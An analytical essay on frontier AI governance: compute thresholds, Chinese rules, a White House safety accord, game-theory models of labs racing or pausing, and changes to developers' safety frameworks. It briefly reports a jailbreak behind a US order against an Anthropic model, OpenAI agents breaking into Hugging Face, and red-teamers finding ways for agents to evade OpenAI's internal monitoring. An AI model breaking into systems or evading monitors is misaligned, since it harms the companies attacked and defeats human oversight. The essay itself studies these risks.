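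The training threshold exempts companies that train capable models with relatively little compute. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in October 2025 that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, despite their weak test results. DeepSeek's V3, the base for its models at the time, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's.

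Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the compute count includes later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. But LexBlog notes that a developer below the threshold doesn't even have to report a critical incident. According to the think tank Brookings, some critics fear that companies will deliberately stay just under one of the thresholds.

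A follower benefits from a fixed threshold even if it never tries to avoid it. As methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. If the amount needed fell to a third each year (an invented rate), a model that takes a leader 10²⁶ operations today would take a follower less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The follower could then build an equally dangerous model without the leader's duties.

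### Anthropic's disclosure

California's threshold misses many leading models too. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a statement on 4 December by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's remark that many models used "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes later training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded the threshold.

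Thresholds benefit anyone who trains efficiently, so they don't simply burden leaders and spare challengers. Anthropic thinks it is more efficient than its rivals. If so, a less efficient challenger could cross the threshold with a weaker model. McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which McCandlish thinks might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company deserves some credit for requesting a rule that would restrict it more than its competitors. The lower threshold would still not have covered DeepSeek's V3.

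Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's figures and discussed using them to help developers limit their own pace. Gains from a more efficient training run would at least show up in the loss. But pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws with the same base model, so a limit based on loss alone would have treated the two models as the same.

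A better rule would combine computing power with tests of what a model can do. The EU already allows for this, because the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. California has a slower remedy, which requires its technology department to report each year, starting in 2027, on whether the thresholds need updating.

### China's rules

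Chinese challengers face stricter checks before release than American ones do, but the checks cover different subjects. Under rules that took effect in 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China must generally pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under the national standard for the tests, a model should refuse at least 95% of a list of questions on forbidden topics and no more than 5% of a second list of questions that it ought to answer.

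The two lists are a sensible way to test for both weak safeguards and excessive refusals. But the standard mostly concerns political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms. Official guidance from September 2025 does discuss weapons and loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it.

The 2023 rules also leave out models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. When Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, Chinese regulators don't check the service, and the training threshold in California's law may exclude the model too.

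China's rules nevertheless weaken the common excuse that safety testing is too expensive. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba already have to maintain test questions, measure refusals and show the results to officials. Adding questions about pathogens would cost much less than building such a system from scratch. If the Chinese government required those questions, these companies would probably comply faster than they have followed any example set by Anthropic.

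### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Musk signed for xAI himself.

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

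1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
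4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer resembles the audits that California dropped from its bill. It also goes further than xAI's previous commitments, because xAI had until then tested its own models with its own questions and chosen which results to publish.

But the accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

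The accord adds little to what the leaders were already doing. Deutscher (2026) observes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the participating companies had already adopted several of the practices. Any effect would therefore have to come mostly from changes at Meta and xAI, the two challengers that signed. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot are not part of the accord, nor are newer American companies such as Thinking Machines.

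Meta and xAI eventually published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, so they may keep this promise too. But an outside audit is harder to produce than a document, and the accord sets no deadline that would make a delay obvious.

The closest thing to a sign of compliance comes from Anthropic, a leader. In November, the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for the assessment. The third layer calls for this kind of outside scrutiny, but METR did not present the assessment as part of the accord, and Anthropic had been moving towards such arrangements anyway.

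The assessment also shows that an audit can leave the public without much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the redactions mattered. A challenger with more to hide could agree to an audit on similar terms, and outsiders would then depend heavily on the auditor's willingness to disclose what was missing.

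### The order against Claude Fable 5

Three and a half months before the accord, the US government had acted much more forcefully. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the order as a reversal of US policy. The order was the first government intervention to lead a company to suspend general access to a model.

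The order rested on export control powers, not on a law about AI safety, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believes officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

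Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on Fable 5 that summer and found no universal jailbreak, which supports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards were unusually strong. Anthropic also argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases of frontier models would essentially stop.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to seek out and fix security weaknesses itself, to work on standards for later models and to tell officials about malicious use. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, so these commitments had a real threat behind them, unlike the promises in the accord.

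It can make sense for governments to put the most pressure on leaders, since the strongest model can usually do the most damage. A challenger that expects to reach the same level might also prepare for similar treatment. But xAI released Grok 4.5 without a model card about a week after the order ended, and in August it began selling the next version through Amazon. A challenger could easily conclude from this that officials care about how capable a model is and who made it, and not about how its safeguards compare with a rival's.

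Anthropic said it would accept a law that let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Such a law could apply the same test to xAI. It would have much less force against Z.ai, because the US government could order American websites to stop hosting GLM-5.3 but could not disable copies people had already downloaded.

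## How should a leader respond, in theory, to a rival that will not slow down?

In most recent theoretical models, a leader that slows down alone gives up much of its chance of winning and removes only part of the danger. Slowing down works better when the rival might do the same. If the danger is high enough, a leader can gain from slowing down for a while even if the rival never does.

These models are mainly about speed, but they also apply to most safety norms, which concern testing and safeguards, because testing takes time. The models generally assume that firms pursue their own profits and know how dangerous the technology is, and their numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

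### A promise that rivals believe

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

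When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of firms, building AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

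A leader in this position may gain by staying in the race and promising to be careful, but it gains little by leaving. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one firm convinces the others that it will invest more in safety and move more cautiously, they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This is probably because a firm doesn't have to move as fast to keep up with a slower rival, so it can invest more in safety.

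All of this depends on rivals believing the leader's promise. A competitor that suspects the leader of racing in secret has no reason to relax, and a policy the leader can rewrite at any time does little to reassure it.

A leader might also try to raise more money. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI less dangerous if there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra money on safety, but more dangerous if there are many.

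If a new entrant is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, it could encourage private firms to be more careful.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan's model of three identical labs quantifies what a leader achieves by holding back alone. It covers a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout.

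Racing labs spend 50%, get through the period in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06%, the same as under complete openness. It would also stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from an AI Futures Project scenario, which Gan uses as a starting point. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%.

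The table shows what happens when only one lab holds back. The last column is calculated from Gan's formulas for arrival dates and winning odds, assuming no catastrophe occurs.

| Research share of the lab that holds back | Rivals' research share | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three labs did the same | Chance that the restrained lab wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
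| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | About 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | About 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | About 1% |

Even a lab that almost stops its research achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring, and it practically gives up the prize. Most of the benefit comes from the lab's own withdrawal. If its rivals had not reacted, the risk would still have fallen from 75% to about 61%, because one of three sources of danger would have nearly disappeared. The rivals do slow down in response, but this lowers the risk by only about another 4 points.

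In this model, rivals don't always slow down when one lab drops back. Their chances of winning improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But if there are at least two rivals, their odds also move closer to even. A head start changes the result most when the odds are even, so they also have more reason to speed up.

When labs are nearly level, whether rivals slow in response to one lab's restraint depends on the number of labs and on how large the prize is compared with the business that each lab keeps whoever wins. With two labs, the rival always slows a little. With three, the rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than three times that business, and with four, more than eight times. Below those thresholds, they speed up. Each new entrant therefore makes it less likely that a leader's restraint will slow the others. In Gan's standard case, the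 prize is worth exactly three times that business, so with three labs a very small act of restraint gets no response.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. The labs would still gain just as much from hurrying, so the accord would not slow them. It could still reduce the danger if its audits led to more safety work. In the model, if every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

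The model probably exaggerates how much the labs would speed up. In it, labs earn nothing from serving customers during the race, so they lose nothing by taking computing power away from those customers. Real companies need that income. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a failed audit would delay an AI model.

### A rival that may never stop

Gan's labs choose a pace once and keep to it, so they can't react to what they see. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop advancing their technology. Each advances at the same steady speed until it stops permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have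 built.

A firm weighs the growth in its profits against the risk of disaster. If another month of development would permanently raise its profits by 3%, it continues when the risk is 2% but would rather stop when the risk is 4%, provided that its rival stops too. If each firm can immediately see the other stop and knows the other is rational, neither goes past the point where stopping together becomes worthwhile, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will follow.

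Now suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops, however dangerous the technology gets. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very risky technology. If their unit of time is a year, a race has a 63% chance of ending in disaster within the first year. Measured in years of current profit, their formulas give each firm these payoffs:

- 10 if both stop now
- 1.2 if both race until disaster strikes
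- 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does

A leader that is certain its rival will never stop does better by racing, because stopping would lose it business without making it any safer. But the leader is rarely certain. It loses only about 0.4 if it stops alone and gains almost 9 if both stop, so even a small chance that the rival is rational can justify stopping.

How small depends on how soon a firm learns that its rival has stopped. "Trust" here means the probability that a rival is rational. With the same illustrative values and an average delay of two years, there are three possibilities.

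| Level of trust | Probability that the rival is rational | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 8.7% | They always race until disaster. |
| Intermediate | 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may all stop at once or may all race, depending on what they expect of each other. |
| High | Above 17.4% | Stopping first pays if the rival seems likely to hold out, so racing forever becomes less likely. |

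At intermediate trust, neither firm will stop first in the hope that the other follows. They can stop only if both expect to stop at the same moment, so a public agreement or an agreed date is valuable. At high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks quickly. If each thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, that chance is at most about 4%.

Faster detection can increase the trust firms need for stopping to be possible before it reduces it. The firms need at least 7.5% trust with an average detection delay of three years, and 11% with a delay of one year. The requirement then falls to 7.9% with a delay of six months and 4.7% with immediate detection.

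Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make cooperation harder, because it makes waiting for proof less dangerous. A firm can keep racing until it sees its rival stop, and then stop too. When news is slow, waiting adds a long period of danger, so the firm would rather stop at the agreed moment. Faster news shortens that period and makes waiting tempting, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Faster news also benefits a firm that stops first, because its rival follows sooner, but this benefit is large enough to restore cooperation only when detection is very quick.

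Mistrust does far more damage than delay in this example. If each firm were certain that the other was rational, racing forever would be an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeded 15 years.

### Pausing without giving up

A real leader can slow down and speed up again, and Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, which firms can exceed, and danger arises only when the most advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Firms "pace" when they advance no faster than safety research does.

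If racing is only slightly dangerous, pacing can't last, because each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the danger is moderate, permanent racing and pacing are both possible outcomes, and each firm prefers pacing. If the danger is high, permanent racing is no longer a possible outcome, though pacing still is. In that case, a leader facing a rival that always races gains by slowing for a short time, because a brief period without danger is worth more than the ground it loses.

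The moderate case is the hardest for a leader. In one example, the leader is slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety research. It slows down while the rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are permanently safe. If the rival races on, the leader has lost its lead, and its payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small partly because the lead was small, but the example suggests that a leader can give a rival the chance to cooperate without losing much.

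The leader finds out whether this has worked only after losing its lead. A firm that is behind races even in the cooperative outcome, so a challenger's refusal to slow down while catching up is poor evidence that it would still refuse once it had caught up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep new models internal for a fixed time before deploying them, so that rivals can't see them. A firm that breaks a promise to pace itself can race unnoticed for that whole time. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed, each year of secrecy gives the cheat a lead worth half a year of full-speed work. Its rival can't close that lead after finding out and starting to race.

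When the danger is low, firms cannot sustain pacing, however short the delay before deployment. When it is moderate, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, and when it is high, they can do so whatever the delay. Firms can gain by committing to reveal their progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator from an organisation such as METR.

Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a shorter delay never hurts in this model. Every firm is certain that its rival is rational, so none waits for proof before slowing down. The model also assumes that an internal AI model poses no danger until its developer deploys it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, is a clear counterexample, so letting outsiders see internal AI models may be even more useful than the theory implies.

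### The firm that thinks it is safer

A leader may also believe that everyone will be safer if it wins. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how this belief can make a cautious firm hurry. In the model, two competitors each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The winner takes everything if the AGI is safe, and both suffer equally if it isn't.

If the competitors are equally safe, the risk of disaster is the same whoever deploys first, so the size of the harm from a disaster does not affect the choice between leading and following. But a firm that thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two AGIs' probabilities of being safe.

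Suppose that deployment costs 50, a disaster would cost each competitor 200, and a firm thinks its AGI is 90% likely to be safe. If it thinks its rival's AGI is just as safe, it would rather deploy first when AGI is worth more than about 56. That threshold falls to about 33 if it thinks the rival's AGI is only 80% likely to be safe, and to about 11 if it thinks that and a disaster would cost 400. So when a firm thinks its rival's AGI is less safe than its own, a worse potential disaster gives it more reason to deploy first.

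This argument holds only while the firm is safer than its rivals, and hurrying can destroy that advantage. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, so if the firm rushed enough to lower its probability of safety from 90% to 80%, the premium would disappear. Several firms can also each believe they are the safest. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as leaders who have justified moving fast this way. If three companies believe this, all three hurry even though at least two are wrong.

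I find it harder to accept another assumption, that if one firm holds back, the other will certainly deploy. If the rival would have waited too, deploying first creates an avoidable danger instead of preventing a more dangerous launch. The saviour argument is therefore strongest when the rival won't slow down, and a leader that uses it should have good evidence that its rival won't.

The leader can also make losing less costly by agreeing with its rival that the winner will share the value of AGI. In Tan's model with equally safe competitors, if the winner gave the loser a quarter of the value, AGI would have to be worth twice as much as it would without sharing before either firm would rush to deploy it. If they split the value equally, neither would rush. The agreement would need to be binding, because the winner would gain by breaking it.

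Being first isn't always an advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms deploy too early when the first mover has an advantage, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost. A follower that plans to learn from the leader's mistakes may be willing to let the leader go first.

### When the rivals are not equals

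In most of these models, including Gan's, the firms are equals. In both models by Fudenberg and Koh, the firms have the same top speed and earn profits in the same way, although in one a firm can start ahead. Tan's competitors differ only in how safe they think they are. Armstrong and colleagues modeled unequal teams, but their teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to a leader's restraint.

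The results therefore apply to challengers only indirectly. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is attractive because a firm keeps its current profits, worth ten years of income in the example. A start-up with no profits would keep nothing by stopping, so it could be rational and still behave like the type that never stops. A leader that considered only whether such a rival was rational would trust it too much. A rich challenger such as Meta may behave more like the firms in the models.

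A challenger would also have less reason to accept a common speed limit than evenly matched labs would. Gan's three labs each have a one-in-three chance of winning with or without the limit, so they give up nothing relative to one another. A developer that is a year behind would stay behind if everyone slowed down equally, so it might reasonably ask for something in return, such as a share of the leader's winnings or permission to catch up before the limit applied to it.

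## Have the leading developers raised or lowered their standards?

The leading developers now promise less about stopping work on a dangerous model, but most of their safeguards have become stronger. Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have changed their frameworks to make allowances when rivals have weaker safeguards. Over the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI built the strongest safeguards that outsiders have tested. There is little evidence that challengers caused either trend, although the new wording gives them more influence over what the leaders do next.

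The table lists the main changes at the three leaders and at Meta, a challenger that made a similar change.

| Date | Developer | What became weaker | What became stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Added a competitor clause and stopped covering persuasion | Began requiring a written report on a risky model's safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard | Switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse |
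| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its unilateral pledge to pause | Promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| April 2026 | Meta | Replaced a promise to "stop development" with softer wording | Lowered its main danger threshold and added loss of control |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Allowed for rivals' weaker safeguards when judging risk | Added earlier warning thresholds and tighter security |

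### OpenAI's competitor clause

The best-known competitor clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company updated on 15 April 2025. The framework defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it has two danger levels. A model with High capability could make existing kinds of severe harm much more likely, for example by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat, such as a highly dangerous new pathogen.

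If another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger. It may do so only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- concludes that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announces the change publicly
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares evidence of this.

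OpenAI's reason is that a reckless release by another developer could raise the risk everyone faces and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

These are real restrictions, especially the duty to announce a change. But how strict the last one is depends on how careless the other developer is. For example, almost any filter would be more protective than the easily bypassed safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. With a rival like that, only the condition about overall risk would limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

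OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and one factor it considers is the risk that other companies' models already pose. The special duty to make an announcement applies only to the competitor clause, not to this assessment.

The update weakened the framework in other ways. It dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) it would handle through other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI doesn't set a level of assurance and so hasn't committed to much. The update does retain OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

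### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a larger change, because its earlier pledge didn't depend on what anyone else did. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. That pledge is missing from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

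Anthropic gave three reasons for dropping its pledge. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. I think dropping the pledge was the right choice of the two, because a pledge that could never constrain the company would have misled people.

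Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that making unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

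An appendix to the policy describes what Anthropic will do in three situations once a model is "highly capable", meaning roughly that it can double the pace of AI progress. The last row of this table follows from the other three.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Yes, until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead |
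| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures | Yes, until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could match at similar cost | No, but it promises a significant effort to match it |
| At least one close competitor has weak safety measures | No |

One careless company that may soon have a highly capable model can therefore release Anthropic from its promise to delay, even if that company isn't in the lead. Uncertainty can also release Anthropic, because it promises to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and a secretive challenger is unlikely to supply any.

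In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It already had that freedom, so the clarification didn't restore the pledge.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind had made a weaker commitment to begin with. In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that if it lacked adequate protections for a dangerous model, its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold", which left the decision open. In version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), published on 17 April 2026, the passage on response plans no longer mentioned a hold, though the company still said it would not deploy a model whose risk was unacceptable.

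Rivals' behaviour now affects what Google considers acceptable. If similarly capable public models have few protections, Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk. It may also protect model weights less securely than it recommends if other developers use the same level of security for similar models. This gives Google more freedom than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI, because Google doesn't have to announce an adjustment or remain more protective than the weakest rival.

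Google DeepMind explains that some protections are worth much less to society unless all the relevant companies adopt them. For example, a thief who can't steal one company's model weights may steal another's. But a company can use the same argument to justify waiting for everyone else to adopt them.

Meta's change is less clearly a retreat. In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta said it would "stop development" of a model that reached the critical risk level if safeguards couldn't reduce the danger. In the replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the corresponding measure is "Develop with Mitigations". But Meta also says there that it will continue developing such a model only after safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower, so it would still have to stop if no safeguard could do that.

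Meta also made its main test stricter. The old thresholds required that a model "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while the new ones require only a substantial contribution. A model that gave a terrorist important help could have passed the old test if another company's model gave the same help, but it would fail the new one. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework more rigorous but doesn't explain why Meta dropped the words "stop development".

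### Did the changes undermine safety frameworks?

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that all four companies had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by weakening their pledges to pause. The case is strongest against Anthropic, which had made the clearest pledge and presented its policy as an example for others.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises deserved much trust. Anthropic's new promises may be easier to keep, but outsiders have more reason to wonder whether it will rewrite them too.

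It still seems too strong to me to say that the leading developers have lowered their standards across the board. Google never firmly promised a pause in its framework, and Meta's new framework is stricter in some respects. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, calls Google's update a meaningful improvement, even though the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. The new thresholds require Google to assess some dangers before they become severe.

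### Has any developer used a competitor clause?

OpenAI has no public record of using its clause, and its rules require it to announce any use. By the autumn of 2026 it arguably had grounds to use the clause, because anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had strong hacking skills, though OpenAI would first have had to decide whether that model met its definition of High capability. OpenAI kept the registration requirement for its own most capable hacking models.

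Anthropic changed its policy because it feared that careful developers would pause while careless ones moved ahead. In February 2026, it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It has not since announced that a careless rival's actions have released it from a promise to delay.

Outsiders can't tell whether Google has accepted weaker safeguards on one of its models because a competitor's were worse. Gemini's poor results in FAR.AI's tests could reflect such a decision, but they could equally reflect less effort or different priorities.

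### Stronger safeguards

Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better filters, and that it met the stricter ASL-3 standard of May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Some other companies have since added filters against biological weapons too. In its new policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet in the same month. On 14 May 2025, it dropped the requirement to guard against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal the model. Anthropic argued that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to get unguarded access through a universal jailbreak than through stolen weights. That is a reasonable argument about where the danger lies, but the timing made it look convenient. By contrast, Google added measures against insiders, including background checks and dedicated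 teams, to its recommended security in April 2026.

The clearest example of restraint is Anthropic's four-month delay in releasing its Mythos-class models, which began at about the time the company dropped its pledge to pause training. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in nearly every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Anthropic continued its research, so the delay fell short of the old pledge, but it was costly and no competitor had forced it.

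OpenAI's biggest recent improvement is in how it monitors its own agents. After some of them broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI has since said, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), that it monitors every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

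This improvement also shows that OpenAI had previously left part of its own training unmonitored, even though it had strong filters against dangerous requests from users.

Outside testing has increased as well. The institute's reviewers gave OpenAI the highest score for risk assessment, partly because it works with a wide range of external testers. But OpenAI's framework commits it to external testing only when the company decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

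Anthropic has made more detailed promises. Reviewers of its risk reports should see them within a week of the board seeing them, with redactions only for legal reasons, and publish their comments within about 30 days. Anthropic also plans to pay for an outside check about once a year on whether it has followed its procedures. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to approve its reviewers and to request a review. These powers matter because Anthropic requires outside review only in certain circumstances, which its models didn't yet meet when the policy took effect.

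OpenAI's testing before release may have become weaker. The Decoder noted in 2025 that, according to earlier reports, the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI says in its framework that frequent releases require automated tests, with slower expert studies from time to time. Automation can save time without making the tests worse, but it is less likely than expert study to reveal a danger nobody thought to test for.

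### What caused the changes

The dangers that developers found in their own models best explain the stronger safeguards. Anthropic built its biological filters as its models approached a dangerous level of knowledge, and it held back Mythos because of what the model could do. OpenAI extended its monitoring after its own agents attacked another company.

That danger may also help explain why Anthropic dropped its pledge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it published the new policy. A promise about distant models becomes harder to keep when those models are nearly ready. Anthropic might have faced that problem even without challengers, since OpenAI and Google were close behind or ahead of it.

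New law has clearly changed what developers write in their policies. OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law and the European code of practice. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the threshold in OpenAI's voluntary framework. It also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. The law thus led OpenAI to restore part of what it had removed in April 2025, when it stopped covering persuasion. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

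Government pressure affected particular model releases more than the wording of policies. The order against Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to promise more security work, and the Future of Life Institute says that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. But a government that wants American companies to move quickly can also weaken standards. Anthropic named the anti-regulatory climate as one of its reasons for the new policy.

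Rivalry among the leaders pushes safety standards both up and down. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. It also credited Meta's framework with informing its criteria for choosing which risks to track, so a leader learned from a challenger. This is good evidence that developers copy one another's safety practices. Yet the competitors that Anthropic's executive said were "blazing ahead" sound more like OpenAI and Google than like companies several months behind.

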